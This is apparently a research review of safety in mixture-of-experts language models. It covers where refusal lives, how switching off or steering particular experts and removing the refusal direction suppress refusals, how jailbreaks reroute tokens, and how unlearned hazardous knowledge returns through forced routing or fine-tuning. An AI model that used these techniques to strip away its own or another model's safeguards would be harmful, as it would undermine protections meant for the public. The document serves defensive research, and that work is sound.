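Safety training, which follows pretraining, teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, this training might place refusal in a few experts, so that losing those experts would disable it. It might instead place refusal in the residual stream and in components that every token uses, and the choice of experts would then matter much less.

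### The refusal direction and two hypotheses

Both ideas build on a finding about dense models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran harmful and harmless prompts through chat models and compared the average residual-stream vector h for each kind:

r = mean of h on harmful prompts − mean of h on harmless prompts

Refusal depended largely on one direction, r, in the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions. Removing the component of the activations along r suppressed refusal, and adding r made the models refuse harmless requests.

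According to the safety-expert hypothesis, safety training teaches the router to send harmful requests to a few experts, which produce the refusal. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence based on this view, and cites as evidence that safety data produces more rigid and uneven routing than general data. However, harmful test prompts resemble each other in subject and phrasing, which could make their routing uneven even if no expert specialised in safety.

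The alternative is that routing follows the topic of a request. A harmful question about locks and a harmless one would take much the same route, and the residual stream would carry the difference between refusing and answering, as in a dense model. If there are safety experts, by contrast, a harmful request should take a different route from a harmless request on the same topic, and switching off a few experts should reduce refusal without doing much other damage.

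### Finding safety experts by counting

The main evidence for safety experts comes from Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEx*. Their method identifies experts from how often the router picks them:

1. Collect harmful requests, versions of the same requests reworded to get past a model's refusals (jailbreaks), and harmless requests.
2. For each expert, divide the number of tokens the router sent to it by the total number of tokens.
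3. Repeat the count on several random samples of the prompts, and keep only the experts that rank among the most used in every sample.
4. Compare the resulting lists. Experts on the lists for both plain and jailbroken harmful requests count as detectors of harm. Experts on the list for plain harmful requests only count as controllers of refusal, because the router stops favouring them when the model is jailbroken.
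5. Switch off the controllers and measure how often the model refuses.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method identified 12 of the 6,144 experts as controllers. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate by 22 percentage points, from 93.6 to 71.6 percent. In three older models, disabling two to five experts lowered the rate by 19.6 to 22.4 points.

The 12 experts are 0.2 percent of the total, but that understates their share of the computation. Each token runs only 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in all, and the method selects from the most used experts. If all 12 would have run on a given token, switching them off changes about 3 percent of its expert computations. More than three quarters of the refusals remained with the 12 experts switched off, so even on these figures they are far from the whole refusal mechanism.

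It is less clear whether these experts have a special connection to safety. Lai and colleagues did not run a control that switched off random experts that ran equally often. The closest comparison is a version of the method without repeated sampling, which selected 15 experts. Switching those off caused a drop of only 7 points, so the effect depends on which experts are chosen. But the method never excludes experts that harmless requests also use, and Lai and colleagues found that harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones had similar routing patterns. A "controller" might therefore be an expert that handles plainly worded requests of any kind, which the router uses less when a jailbreak changes the wording.

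Switching off these experts also badly damages the model's general abilities. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, repeated the intervention on six models and found that average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 77.8 to 50.1 percent. A badly damaged model may fail to refuse because it no longer writes coherent answers, and a refusal rate alone can't rule this out. But harmful answers also rose, from 8.9 to 32.0 percent of harmful requests, so at least part of the lost refusal was real compliance. Published attacks have exploited this concentration of refusal in particular experts, and Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, found that switching selected experts on or off can make a model safer or less safe.

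### Comparing routes for refusal and for topic

Zhang and colleagues also tested what affects routing, using two measures to compare texts. The first is the number of experts that two texts share among their eight most-used in a layer, averaged over layers. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities that the router assigns to the experts for each text, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

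The first test compared the routes a model used for two prewritten continuations of the same harmful request, one a refusal and the other a compliant answer. The control compared the routes for refusals of different harmful requests.

| Model | Experts in common (of 8): same request, refusal and compliance | Experts in common (of 8): different requests, both refusals | Divergence: same request | Divergence: different requests |
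|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

In all three models, changing the request altered the route more than changing from refusal to compliance did. This favours the topic hypothesis, though how strongly depends on the measure. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the request produced 26 times as much divergence as changing from refusal to compliance, but left only about half an expert fewer in common per layer.

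The result is also compatible with a few experts being important. With an overlap of 7.18, 0.82 experts per layer differ, or about 39 over 48 layers. The 12 experts that Lai and colleagues switched off could all be among these. Averages over whole layers are not sensitive enough to detect such a small group. The test also can't show how the router treats the harmful request itself, because the request was identical in both cases and its tokens took identical routes.

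The second test used harmless coding and translation tasks. Zhang and colleagues put a fixed text designed to induce refusal before each task and measured routing only on the task's tokens. The divergence from the original routing was 0.01 for one task and 0.03 for the other, compared with 0.34 between coding and translation when both had the refusal text. Because the reason to refuse was unrelated to harm, the test separates the effect of refusing from the effect of recognising danger.

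The third test is the most relevant to the dispute. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar topics and sentence structure, for example turning a request for plans to ruin a city into one for plans to build a beautiful city. The divergence was 0.10 within these pairs, compared with 0.24 between random harmful requests and 0.23 between random harmless ones. Topic again mattered more, but the divergence within pairs was still over 40% of that between unrelated requests. The rewriting changed words as well as intent, and the test had no pairs of harmless requests that differed by as many words, so it can't show how much of the 0.10 was a response to harm.

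Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not rule out experts associated with a behaviour, but the tests do show that a model can process a refusal and a compliant answer along nearly the same route.

### Apparent safety experts and the full selection

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Olson and Wheeler (2026) tested whether routing statistics identify the experts that are useful for changing refusal. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, they compared how often it was the router's top choice on harmful and on harmless prompts. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, the difference was small for most experts and much larger for a few, as one would expect if safety experts existed. In Mixtral, the differences were spread over more of the experts.

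gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token, and the top expert's weight averaged only 1.1 times that of the fourth. Together, the four received 15 percent of the router's total probability, barely more than the 12.5 percent that four of 32 experts would receive if the router had no preference. Marbut and colleagues therefore counted all four. The entropy of the routing differences, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference, rose by 38 percent in gpt-oss-20b. By their figures, it rose by about 44 percent in OLMoE and hardly changed in Mixtral.

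Some increase is expected when each token adds four experts to the count instead of one. But the four contribute almost equally to the layer's output, so counting all of them describes the computation better, and the apparent concentration is then much weaker. The formula in *SAFEx* also assumes one expert per token in each layer, although Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight, so the same objection may apply there.

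Marbut and colleagues then calculated a refusal direction for individual experts, using the same method as for the residual stream but only the expert's output. They steered the models with these directions and counted how many harmful requests the models answered. If routing identifies the experts that matter for refusal, directions from apparent safety experts should work better than directions from randomly chosen other experts. In gpt-oss-20b they did: the model answered an average of 32 percent of requests with directions from safety experts and 12 percent with directions from the others. The averages were 25 and 23 percent in Mixtral, and 27 and 28 percent in OLMoE. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to be safe, the pattern in gpt-oss-20b did not change, and safety experts still had no significant advantage in the other two models.

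An expert's output can be closely aligned with refusal even if the router picks that expert about equally often for harmful and harmless prompts. For each model, Marbut and colleagues also identified the expert whose direction most resembled the refusal direction they had calculated from a whole layer's output. Without a system prompt, that expert ranked 269th of 1,024 by routing difference in OLMoE and 56th of 768 in gpt-oss-20b. It ranked first only in Mixtral.

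The direction from a whole layer worked in all three models, so the finding from dense models carries over despite routing. Directions from a single expert achieved 78 percent of the whole-layer effect on average when the researchers could search across layers, but only 54 percent in the layer where the whole-layer direction worked best. Marbut and colleagues attribute this gap to a refusal signal that bypasses the experts. In Mixtral, the single-expert effect in that fixed layer fell from 49 percent without a system prompt to 9 percent with one safety prompt and 1 percent with another. They suggest that attention carries refusals that depend on instructions in the context, while the feed-forward experts store refusals learned in training, but they did not test attention separately.

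This explanation is doubtful for gpt-oss-20b. When Marbut and colleagues steered with a single expert in the fixed layer, the model refused in only 3 percent of cases, but in 59 percent it neither refused nor gave a substantive answer. Steering therefore fell short mostly because the output broke down, not because refusal persisted through another path. In Mixtral, by contrast, 48 percent of the outputs were still refusals. The researchers also ran gpt-oss-20b without its usual written reasoning, so its ordinary refusals may work differently.

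### Experts that matter without being chosen for harm

An expert can be important for refusal even if routing does not depend on harmfulness. Suppose a token's vector has two numbers, one for topic and one for harmfulness, and expert 1 has the router vector (1, 0). A request for help picking a stranger's lock gives (2, 1), and a request for help picking one's own lock gives (2, 0). Both score 2, so both go to expert 1. One neuron in this expert adds the second number to the refusal direction, so the expert contributes 1 to refusal for the stranger's lock and 0 for one's own. Switching off the expert would remove that contribution, but counting how often each expert is selected would show no difference between the two requests.

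Real experts can work this way because they contain separate neurons for different things, as the previous section described. That would explain why Lai and colleagues could reduce refusal by switching off experts even though Zhang and colleagues found that routes mostly follow topic.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar division of labour in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Eighteen of its 19 layers are mixture-of-experts layers, which pick 6 of 128 experts. In the middle of the network, the residual stream contained a direction for harmfulness that was nearly the same in every language tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages (1 means the same direction). Adding this direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests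 in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13 percent.

The change that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to this harm direction and was largest in the late layers. To find its source, Kompella and Mahajan multiplied each component's activation by the gradient of the refusal token's score, which estimates how much the component raises or lowers that score. In the last layer, the experts together contributed +9.5 and attention contributed −8.9, while other layers contributed almost nothing. That layer's shared expert was a major source of the push towards refusal. A shared expert runs on every token, so the router cannot have selected it because a request was harmful.

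The same method found a similar opposition between experts and attention in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared expert. The experts in its last layer contributed +10.2, and attention a few layers earlier contributed −10.2. These figures are first-order estimates, which can miss interactions between components. In Sarvam-30B, halving the last layer's attention output raised refusal, as the estimate predicted. The model refused 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 9 percent. Doubling the output of the last layer's experts mostly produced degraded text. The evidence that experts promote refusal is therefore weaker than the evidence that attention opposes it.

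Kompella and Mahajan also found that some routing responds to harm. They matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one and, in every layer, listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harmfulness. They then compared the English list with the list for an Indian language, dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. This overlap averaged 0.43 in the middle of the network, about ten times what chance would give. Shared wording is unlikely to explain an overlap between languages, so the router must respond partly to meaning that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, which rules out a strict version of the topic hypothesis.

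It does not establish that these experts produce refusals. In the last layer, where the push towards refusal was strongest, the overlap fell to 0.03, no higher than chance. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this could help explain why the model refuses less reliably in Indian languages, since the late layers use different experts in each language to respond to the same harm signal.

### The missing dense baseline

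The 22-point drop in Qwen3-30B-A3B would be evidence about mixture-of-experts models specifically if a comparable dense model dropped much less. Lai and colleagues did not make this comparison, since they did not remove parts of a dense model. Dense models can also stop refusing after a small change, the removal of the single refusal direction, so fragility alone does not show that the router is responsible. However, many neurons across many layers can contribute to that direction, so a dense model might keep refusing after losing a few of them.

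Lai and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 points in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. They interpret this gap as a weakness of the mixture-of-experts design. However, although the two models are nearly the same total size, they differ in the training that shapes refusals, which could account for the whole gap.

A better baseline would compare a mixture-of-experts model with a matched dense model. In the mixture-of-experts model, researchers would switch off the suspected safety experts and, separately, random experts that run equally often. In the dense model, they would remove groups of neurons that do a similar share of the computation, choosing some at random and others by how strongly they respond to harmful requests. They would need to measure general ability and harmful answers as well as refusals, to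 distinguish a loss of safety from a loss of coherence. Sun and colleagues compared switching off random experts with switching off the five or ten most safety-critical ones to test their defence, but that comparison covers only the mixture-of-experts model. If a matched dense model also lost about 22 points, the concentration would come from safety training in transformers generally, and spreading refusal over more experts would address only one form of it.

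## Unlearning and safety training when the router can redirect tokens

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a finished model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Retraining a large model without the relevant text would cost too much, so they use unlearning, a short period of further training meant to have the same effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, this training can appear to succeed while leaving much of the knowledge in place, because the router can send tokens to experts that never held it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can fail in the same way.

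### The two losses and the routing shortcut

Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains text about the unwanted subject, and a retain set of other text. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain loss is low when it does well on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, uses only a forget loss, which is the log-probability of the correct next token. Gradient difference adds the retain loss. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction and holds its vectors for other text in place.

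Researchers usually measure forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Researchers measure general ability with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router weights affect the output, so the gradient of the forget loss reaches the router as well as the experts. Suppose a layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher router score, multiplying its output by its softmax weight over both scores. A four-choice question from the forget set has the hidden state h = (2, 1), and the router vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The router scores are 2 and 1, so expert 1 runs with a weight of 0.73. Expert 1 holds the hazardous fact and, before weighting, adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, while expert 2 would add nothing. The correct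 answer therefore has a logit of 0.73 × 3 = 2.19 and the three wrong answers have logits of 0, which gives the correct answer a probability of 75 percent.

One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 1 has these effects:

1. The gradient reaches both the router and expert 1, because weakening either would make the correct answer less likely.
2. Expert 1's score falls from 2 to 1.26, and expert 2's rises from 1 to 1.74. What expert 1 would add to the correct answer falls only from 3 to 2.82.
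3. Expert 2 now runs instead. The correct answer's probability drops to 25 percent, and the forget loss falls from −0.29 to −1.39.
4. Expert 1 no longer receives the question, so further training on it leaves expert 1 unchanged.

The model has unlearned the fact by the usual measure, but restoring the old router would make expert 1 run again and return the correct answer's probability to 72 percent.

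### Unlearning a single expert

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first described this shortcut in *SEUF*. They applied four unlearning methods to two mixture-of-experts models and tracked which experts the router picked for the forget set. As the forget loss fell, the router's choices overlapped less and less with its original ones. General ability also fell. For example, gradient ascent on Qwen1.5-MoE lowered WMDP accuracy from 42 to 30 percent and MMLU accuracy from 60 to 34 percent. They argue that the newly selected experts never held the hazardous knowledge, so training them to forget it destroys other things.

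When the routers were frozen and only the experts could change, MMLU accuracy still fell to 32 percent and the routers still shifted to different experts. The selection shifted because changes to experts in earlier layers alter the vectors that later routers score.

The proposed remedy, SEUF, finds the expert in the whole model with the highest average router weight on the forget set, and trains only that expert and its router vector. An extra loss term keeps the router selecting it. Combined with RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, SEUF reached 25 percent on WMDP and kept MMLU at 54 percent, while RMU alone left MMLU at 36 percent. Training more experts lowered MMLU accuracy. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at the same level of forgetting, it was 51 percent with one expert and 26 percent with six experts in different layers.

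One expert, with 0.06 percent of the model's parameters, is unlikely to have held everything the model knew about cyberattacks. In Qwen1.5-MoE, training a randomly chosen expert as a control left WMDP accuracy at 35 percent, so the choice of expert mattered. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, the random expert gave 27 percent and the chosen one 29 percent, with MMLU only 2 points lower for the random expert, which adds to the doubt. SEUF may therefore work partly by disrupting how the model processes hazardous text, while other experts and layers keep the knowledge.

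### Constraining the router

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) restrict the router but leave all the experts free to change. They argue that training favours the shortcut of redirecting tokens because one small matrix controls every expert in a layer, and they measured larger gradients for the routers than for the experts' weights.

For each expert j, let u be the change that unlearning would make to its router vector, and let x be the vector of a token from the retain set. GRIP imposes two conditions:

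u · x = 0, if the router originally picked expert j for that token

u · x ≤ m, if it did not

Here m is the gap between expert j's score and the lowest score among the selected experts. The first condition keeps an expert's score the same on the retained text it already handles. The second lets its score on other retained text change, but not enough for the router to pick it.

The changes that satisfy the first condition form the null space of the matrix whose rows are those retain vectors. GRIP gets there by a projection, which subtracts the part of u that lies in the span of the retain vectors:

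u′ = u − U Uᵀ u

The columns of U form an orthonormal basis for the same space. A second procedure then samples tokens at random and, whenever one violates the second condition, makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it.

In the two-expert layer, suppose a retained token with the vector x = (1, 0) also goes to expert 1. The proposed change to expert 1's router vector was (−0.30, −0.15). The projection sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, −0.15), so the retained token's score stays the same. For the forget-set question, expert 1's score now falls only to 1.85, still above expert 2's 1.74. Expert 1 therefore keeps receiving the question, and the next step can erase more of the knowledge stored in its weights.

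But with the same step size, a second step would switch the question to expert 2. The conditions protect the routes of retained text and restrict those of the forget set only where its vectors resemble retained ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a router vector has 2,048 numbers, and an expert's retained tokens typically span about 50 dimensions, according to Zhu and colleagues. That leaves nearly 2,000 dimensions in which the router can still move, so experiments are needed to determine whether GRIP blocks the shortcut.

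Zhu and colleagues measured routing stability on the retain set. For each token, they divided the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning by the number selected at either time. Under gradient difference, stability in Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 0.21, which corresponds to fewer than three of the eight experts staying the same. GRIP kept it at 0.94 or higher with every unlearning method they tried. The results for RMU on the cybersecurity questions were as follows (the original model scored about 70 percent on MMLU):

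| Training | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Routing stability | WMDP-Cyber with original experts forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 37% |
| RMU, routers frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | not tested |
| RMU with SEUF | 25% | 58% | 0.89 | 33% |
| RMU with GRIP | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 27% |

The last column reports a test for hidden knowledge that requires access to the weights. The researchers took forget-set questions whose routes had changed and made the unlearned model use the experts that the original model had used. Accuracy recovered by 11 percentage points after RMU alone, 8 after SEUF and 3 after GRIP. GRIP's advantage depended on both its hard constraint on the router and its training of all experts. The recovery was 7 points when a penalty replaced the constraint, and also when only one expert was trainable.

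The 11 points are direct evidence of the shortcut, but they also suggest that it explains only part of the forgetting. With its original experts restored, the model still scored only 37 percent, while the older and smaller Qwen1.5-MoE scores 42 percent before any unlearning. RMU alone had therefore done more than redirect tokens. The test can also miss remaining knowledge, because training in earlier layers has altered the vectors that the forced experts receive. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. They present the test as a diagnostic rather than a realistic attack, which is fair, since anyone who knows the original routes probably has the original model.

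A faster variant of GRIP runs unlearning without constraints, then corrects each router once to restore the original router scores for retained text. It raises training time by 21 percent, compared with 71 percent for the other variant, and does about as well on MMLU. However, it leaves training free to take the shortcut of redirecting tokens, and the later correction repairs only the routes of retained text. The forced-expert test was therefore most important for this variant, but the researchers ran it only on the other one.

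### Calibrating the retain loss for each expert

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trace the loss of general ability to another effect of routing. The retain loss can protect an expert only through the retained tokens that reach it. If p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that the router sends to an expert, the gradient for that expert is

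−p_f × (average forget gradient) + λ p_r × (average retain gradient)

Suppose an expert receives 40 percent of the forget tokens but 2 percent of the retain tokens. If the weight on the retain loss is λ = 1, the forget gradient has 20 times the weight of the retain gradient in that expert. Raising λ to 20 would balance this expert but would hold back forgetting in an expert that receives equal shares of both.

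The unlearning method TRACE first picks the experts that the router uses unusually often for tokens from the forget set. It trains only those experts and gives extra weight to the retain-set tokens that pass through them. On Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU accuracy fell from 60 percent to 58 percent with TRACE and to 49 percent with SEUF. Both methods brought WMDP accuracy to within about two points of random guessing.

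Most of this gain came from choosing the experts. Selection alone raised MMLU from 23 to 57 percent, and the extra weighting added less than one point. The weighting mattered more when the researchers tried to remove the text of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B. It raised the score for retained knowledge from 55 to 66, above the original model's 62. Xie and colleagues explain that the model had also learned from the retain set, a fan wiki, so part of that gain is new knowledge. They did not force tokens through the original experts, so we can't tell from their results whether the knowledge was erased or only hidden.

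The three methods rest on different assumptions. SEUF assumes that changing one expert is enough. TRACE assumes that the experts to change are those that hazardous text uses most, although heavy use may reflect vocabulary rather than the dangerous facts. GRIP doesn't need to identify the experts, but it assumes that retained text should keep its original routes, and a model that had never seen the forget set might have learned different routes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference matters more when the forget set is large or closely related to what the model should keep.

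### The same shortcut in safety training

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), Liang, Wang and colleagues tested whether safety training also works by redirecting tokens. They fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse jailbroken requests. The share of harmless responses rose from 10–47 percent, depending on the jailbreak method, to 99 or 100 percent. When they made the fine-tuned model use the original model's routes while processing each prompt, the share fell to 54–61 percent. Half to three quarters of the improvement therefore depended on the new routes.

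Their alternative, RASA, works on pairs of prompts. One is a plain harmful request that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbroken version that it answers. RASA alternates between two steps:

1. Find the experts that the jailbroken versions use more often than the plain ones, and train only those experts to refuse, with the routers frozen.
2. Freeze the experts, and train the routers to send jailbroken requests along the same routes as plain ones.

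After RASA, at least 98 percent of responses were harmless for each of the three jailbreaks, and forcing the original routes lowered this only to 94 to 96 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates RASA's robustness, because RASA's training keeps routing close to the original, so forcing the original routes changes little. An attack designed to avoid the retrained experts is a harder test, and it succeeded on 60 percent of attempts after ordinary fine-tuning and 12 percent after RASA.

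Liang and colleagues also restored the retrained experts to their original weights, and the share of harmless responses fell from 100 to 31 percent. When they restored the same number of random experts, it fell only to 92 percent. They take this as evidence that RASA found the right experts, but RASA changes only the experts it selects, so most of the random ones had no changes to undo. Copying the retrained experts into the original model is a more informative test, and it raised the share of harmless responses from 10 to 74 percent.

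RASA raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 5 to 24 percent, though ordinary fine-tuning raised them to at least 50 percent. Its protection also transferred poorly between jailbreaks. When the researchers trained the same model only against persuasive rewording, it gave no harmless responses to a jailbreak that scrambles the order of the text.

*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning after safety training, even on harmless data, changes how the router handles harmful requests and weakens refusals. Its defence, SafeMoE, penalises the difference between the router's probabilities for harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. In Liang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, SafeMoE raised harmless responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B by only 4 to 8 points. The small gain is unsurprising because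 the jailbreaks already worked on the original model, and preserving its routes could not fix that weakness.

### Whether dense models are any better

Only two of these studies include a dense baseline, and those of TRACE and RASA do not. Zhuang and colleagues ran the same four unlearning methods on two dense models, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on two mixture-of-experts models. The dense models generally forgot more and lost less general ability, but the models came from different developers, so architecture was not the only difference. Zhu and colleagues mostly quote results that earlier papers obtained on other dense models. They report that prompt-only attacks, such as rephrasing a question as a poem, raised accuracy by 2.5 points in a dense model, by 4.5 after GRIP and by 11.5 after unconstrained unlearning.

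RMU does not always cause the collapse that Zhuang and Zhu found when it is applied to a model with a router. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) later applied RMU to three recent mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 83 to 44 percent, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 82 percent. In the other two models, MMLU accuracy fell by 1 and 4 points. The collapse may depend on which weights researchers train, for how long and in which model.

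However, the forgetting in Jin and colleagues' experiment was shallow. Qwen3.5's accuracy on the biology questions returned to 78 percent after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed.

Dense models have the same weakness. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In one experiment it describes, researchers recovered 54 percent of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings of text to the prompt, without changing any weights. In others, fine-tuning on different data brought the knowledge back. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), this happens because unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions in a model's internal vectors, and further training easily reverses those changes.

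Routing therefore adds one more way to hide knowledge, but no study has yet compared matched models to measure how much it adds. A developer who replaced a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one would avoid the routing shortcut, but fine-tuning could still restore knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

### Experts that developers can remove

Separate experts could also make knowledge easier to remove if training confined it to some of them, but ordinary training doesn't do this reliably. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed seven of the eight experts that OLMoE was using in a layer, and the median loss rose by less than 0.02 nats per token in every layer tested. In the last layer, though, it rose by more than 2.6 nats on about one token in twenty. A few predictions depend heavily on a layer's experts, but for most tokens the rest of the network compensates for the missing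 experts, so deleting an ordinary expert is an unreliable way to remove a fact.

Developers can instead control which weights learn from which text, a method called gradient routing, although it needs no router. *Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a dense model with 0.7 billion parameters, directing what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The researchers then deleted those neurons and retrained the model on virology text to see whether the knowledge would return. After retraining, its loss was still 0.182 nats higher on WMDP's biology text, but only 0.032 higher on general text. The effect extended well beyond the 20 tokens.

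*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version on a dense 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Text labelled as biology could update only a reserved set of neurons and attention heads. The reserved part was off for text labelled as safe, so the model learned to work without it. Text with no clear label trained the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

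It then took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to restore the model's biology loss to that of a normally trained model, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained with strict filtering, which left biology and related subjects out of the training data, also took 92 million. By this measure, removing the reserved weights was about as durable as never training on the text. The method needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects.

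In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several sensitive subjects at once by adding a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. The label on each text determines which module learns from it, and the developer can later switch each module on or off for different users. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not applied the method to its production models.

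These experiments show that a dense model can also confine knowledge, so the benefit comes more from the training method than from having experts. Experts are still convenient units to add or leave out. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model whose experts train separately on different owners' private data, with no joint training afterwards. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved results by an average of 41 percent across 31 tasks, and users can leave any of them out without retraining. Leaving out an expert removes what the model learned from that expert's dataset, but the public expert may still retain knowledge of the same subject if the public data covers it.

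*EMO* (2026) aims to train separable groups of experts, each usable alone on its subject, without subject labels. During pretraining, the router must select experts for all tokens in a document from the same limited pool, which encourages groups to specialise. Removing a subject is a stricter requirement, because the remaining groups must not contain knowledge of it.

All these methods require control over pretraining. Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, works on a finished mixture-of-experts model, and it deliberately redirects hazardous tokens to other experts:

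1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. Add a copy of each as a new expert, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text runs without them and updates only the old ones, and both update the router. Extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them.
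3. Delete the new experts, and apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. "Fine-tuning" means the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions in every case.

| Model | Original | REX | REX after fine-tuning | RMU | RMU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
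| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Putting the deleted experts back into Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, so the model's ability to answer these questions depended on them. But REX reduced general ability more than RMU did. Qwen3.5's MMLU accuracy fell by 5 points, mostly in biology and health subjects.

Deleting the new experts also contributed less to the accuracy drop in Intern-S2 than it appears to in the table. Deletion lowered accuracy only from 79 to 64 percent, and the RMU step then lowered it to 30 percent. Much of the removal therefore relied on the kind of unlearning that fine-tuning reverses, which may be why Intern-S2's score recovered the most.

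The fine-tuning comparison has a more serious limitation. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX models with the new experts still attached and deleted those experts afterwards, so much of any hazardous knowledge that fine-tuning restored could have collected in the experts and been deleted with them. This matches the situation of a developer who finishes training a model before releasing it. A user who fine-tunes the released model has no such experts to delete, and the comparison does not show how much hazardous knowledge would return in that case.

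## Robustness and run-to-run variation in mixture-of-experts models

Routers could also affect safety outside unlearning and refusal training. A mixture-of-experts model might be easier than a dense one to push into wrong or harmful answers, or might answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Direct comparisons give little reason to think a mixture-of-experts design makes a model more fragile. There is better evidence that routing makes a model's output more sensitive to the software that runs it.

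### Comparisons with dense models

*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of mixture-of-experts and dense models on several kinds of reliability. It paired models from three mixture-of-experts families with dense models that had a similar number of active parameters, at most 3.5 billion. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions without safety examples, the two kinds of model gave about equally harmful answers to malicious requests. The mixture-of-experts models recalled more facts, but most of them did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

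The mixture-of-experts models were on average 2.41 points more accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another in adversarial examples, which people had written to fool strong language models. They were also 1.92 points more accurate at classifying film reviews rewritten in unfamiliar styles, such as those of Shakespeare and the Bible.

Chen and colleagues argue that larger total size can't fully explain this advantage, because it was bigger on adversarial examples than on ordinary ones. In the best-matched pair, a Switch Transformer and a dense T5 model with the same pretraining data, the Switch Transformer led by 2.1 points on the adversarial examples and 1.0 on the ordinary ones. But both models already got about 90 percent of the ordinary examples right and only about half of the adversarial ones. The Switch Transformer made 10 percent fewer errors than T5 on the ordinary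 examples and 4 percent fewer on the adversarial ones, so by that measure it had no special resistance to adversarial inputs.

Training settings mattered about as much as architecture. Expert dropout randomly switches off parts of the experts during fine-tuning. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent improved the Switch Transformer's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text by 2.7 points. In another model, adding a small load-balancing penalty gained about 2 points. A developer could therefore gain or lose the whole advantage over a dense model through one fine-tuning choice. None of these models had the extensive safety training of a current chat model, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models respond to jailbreaks.

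### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

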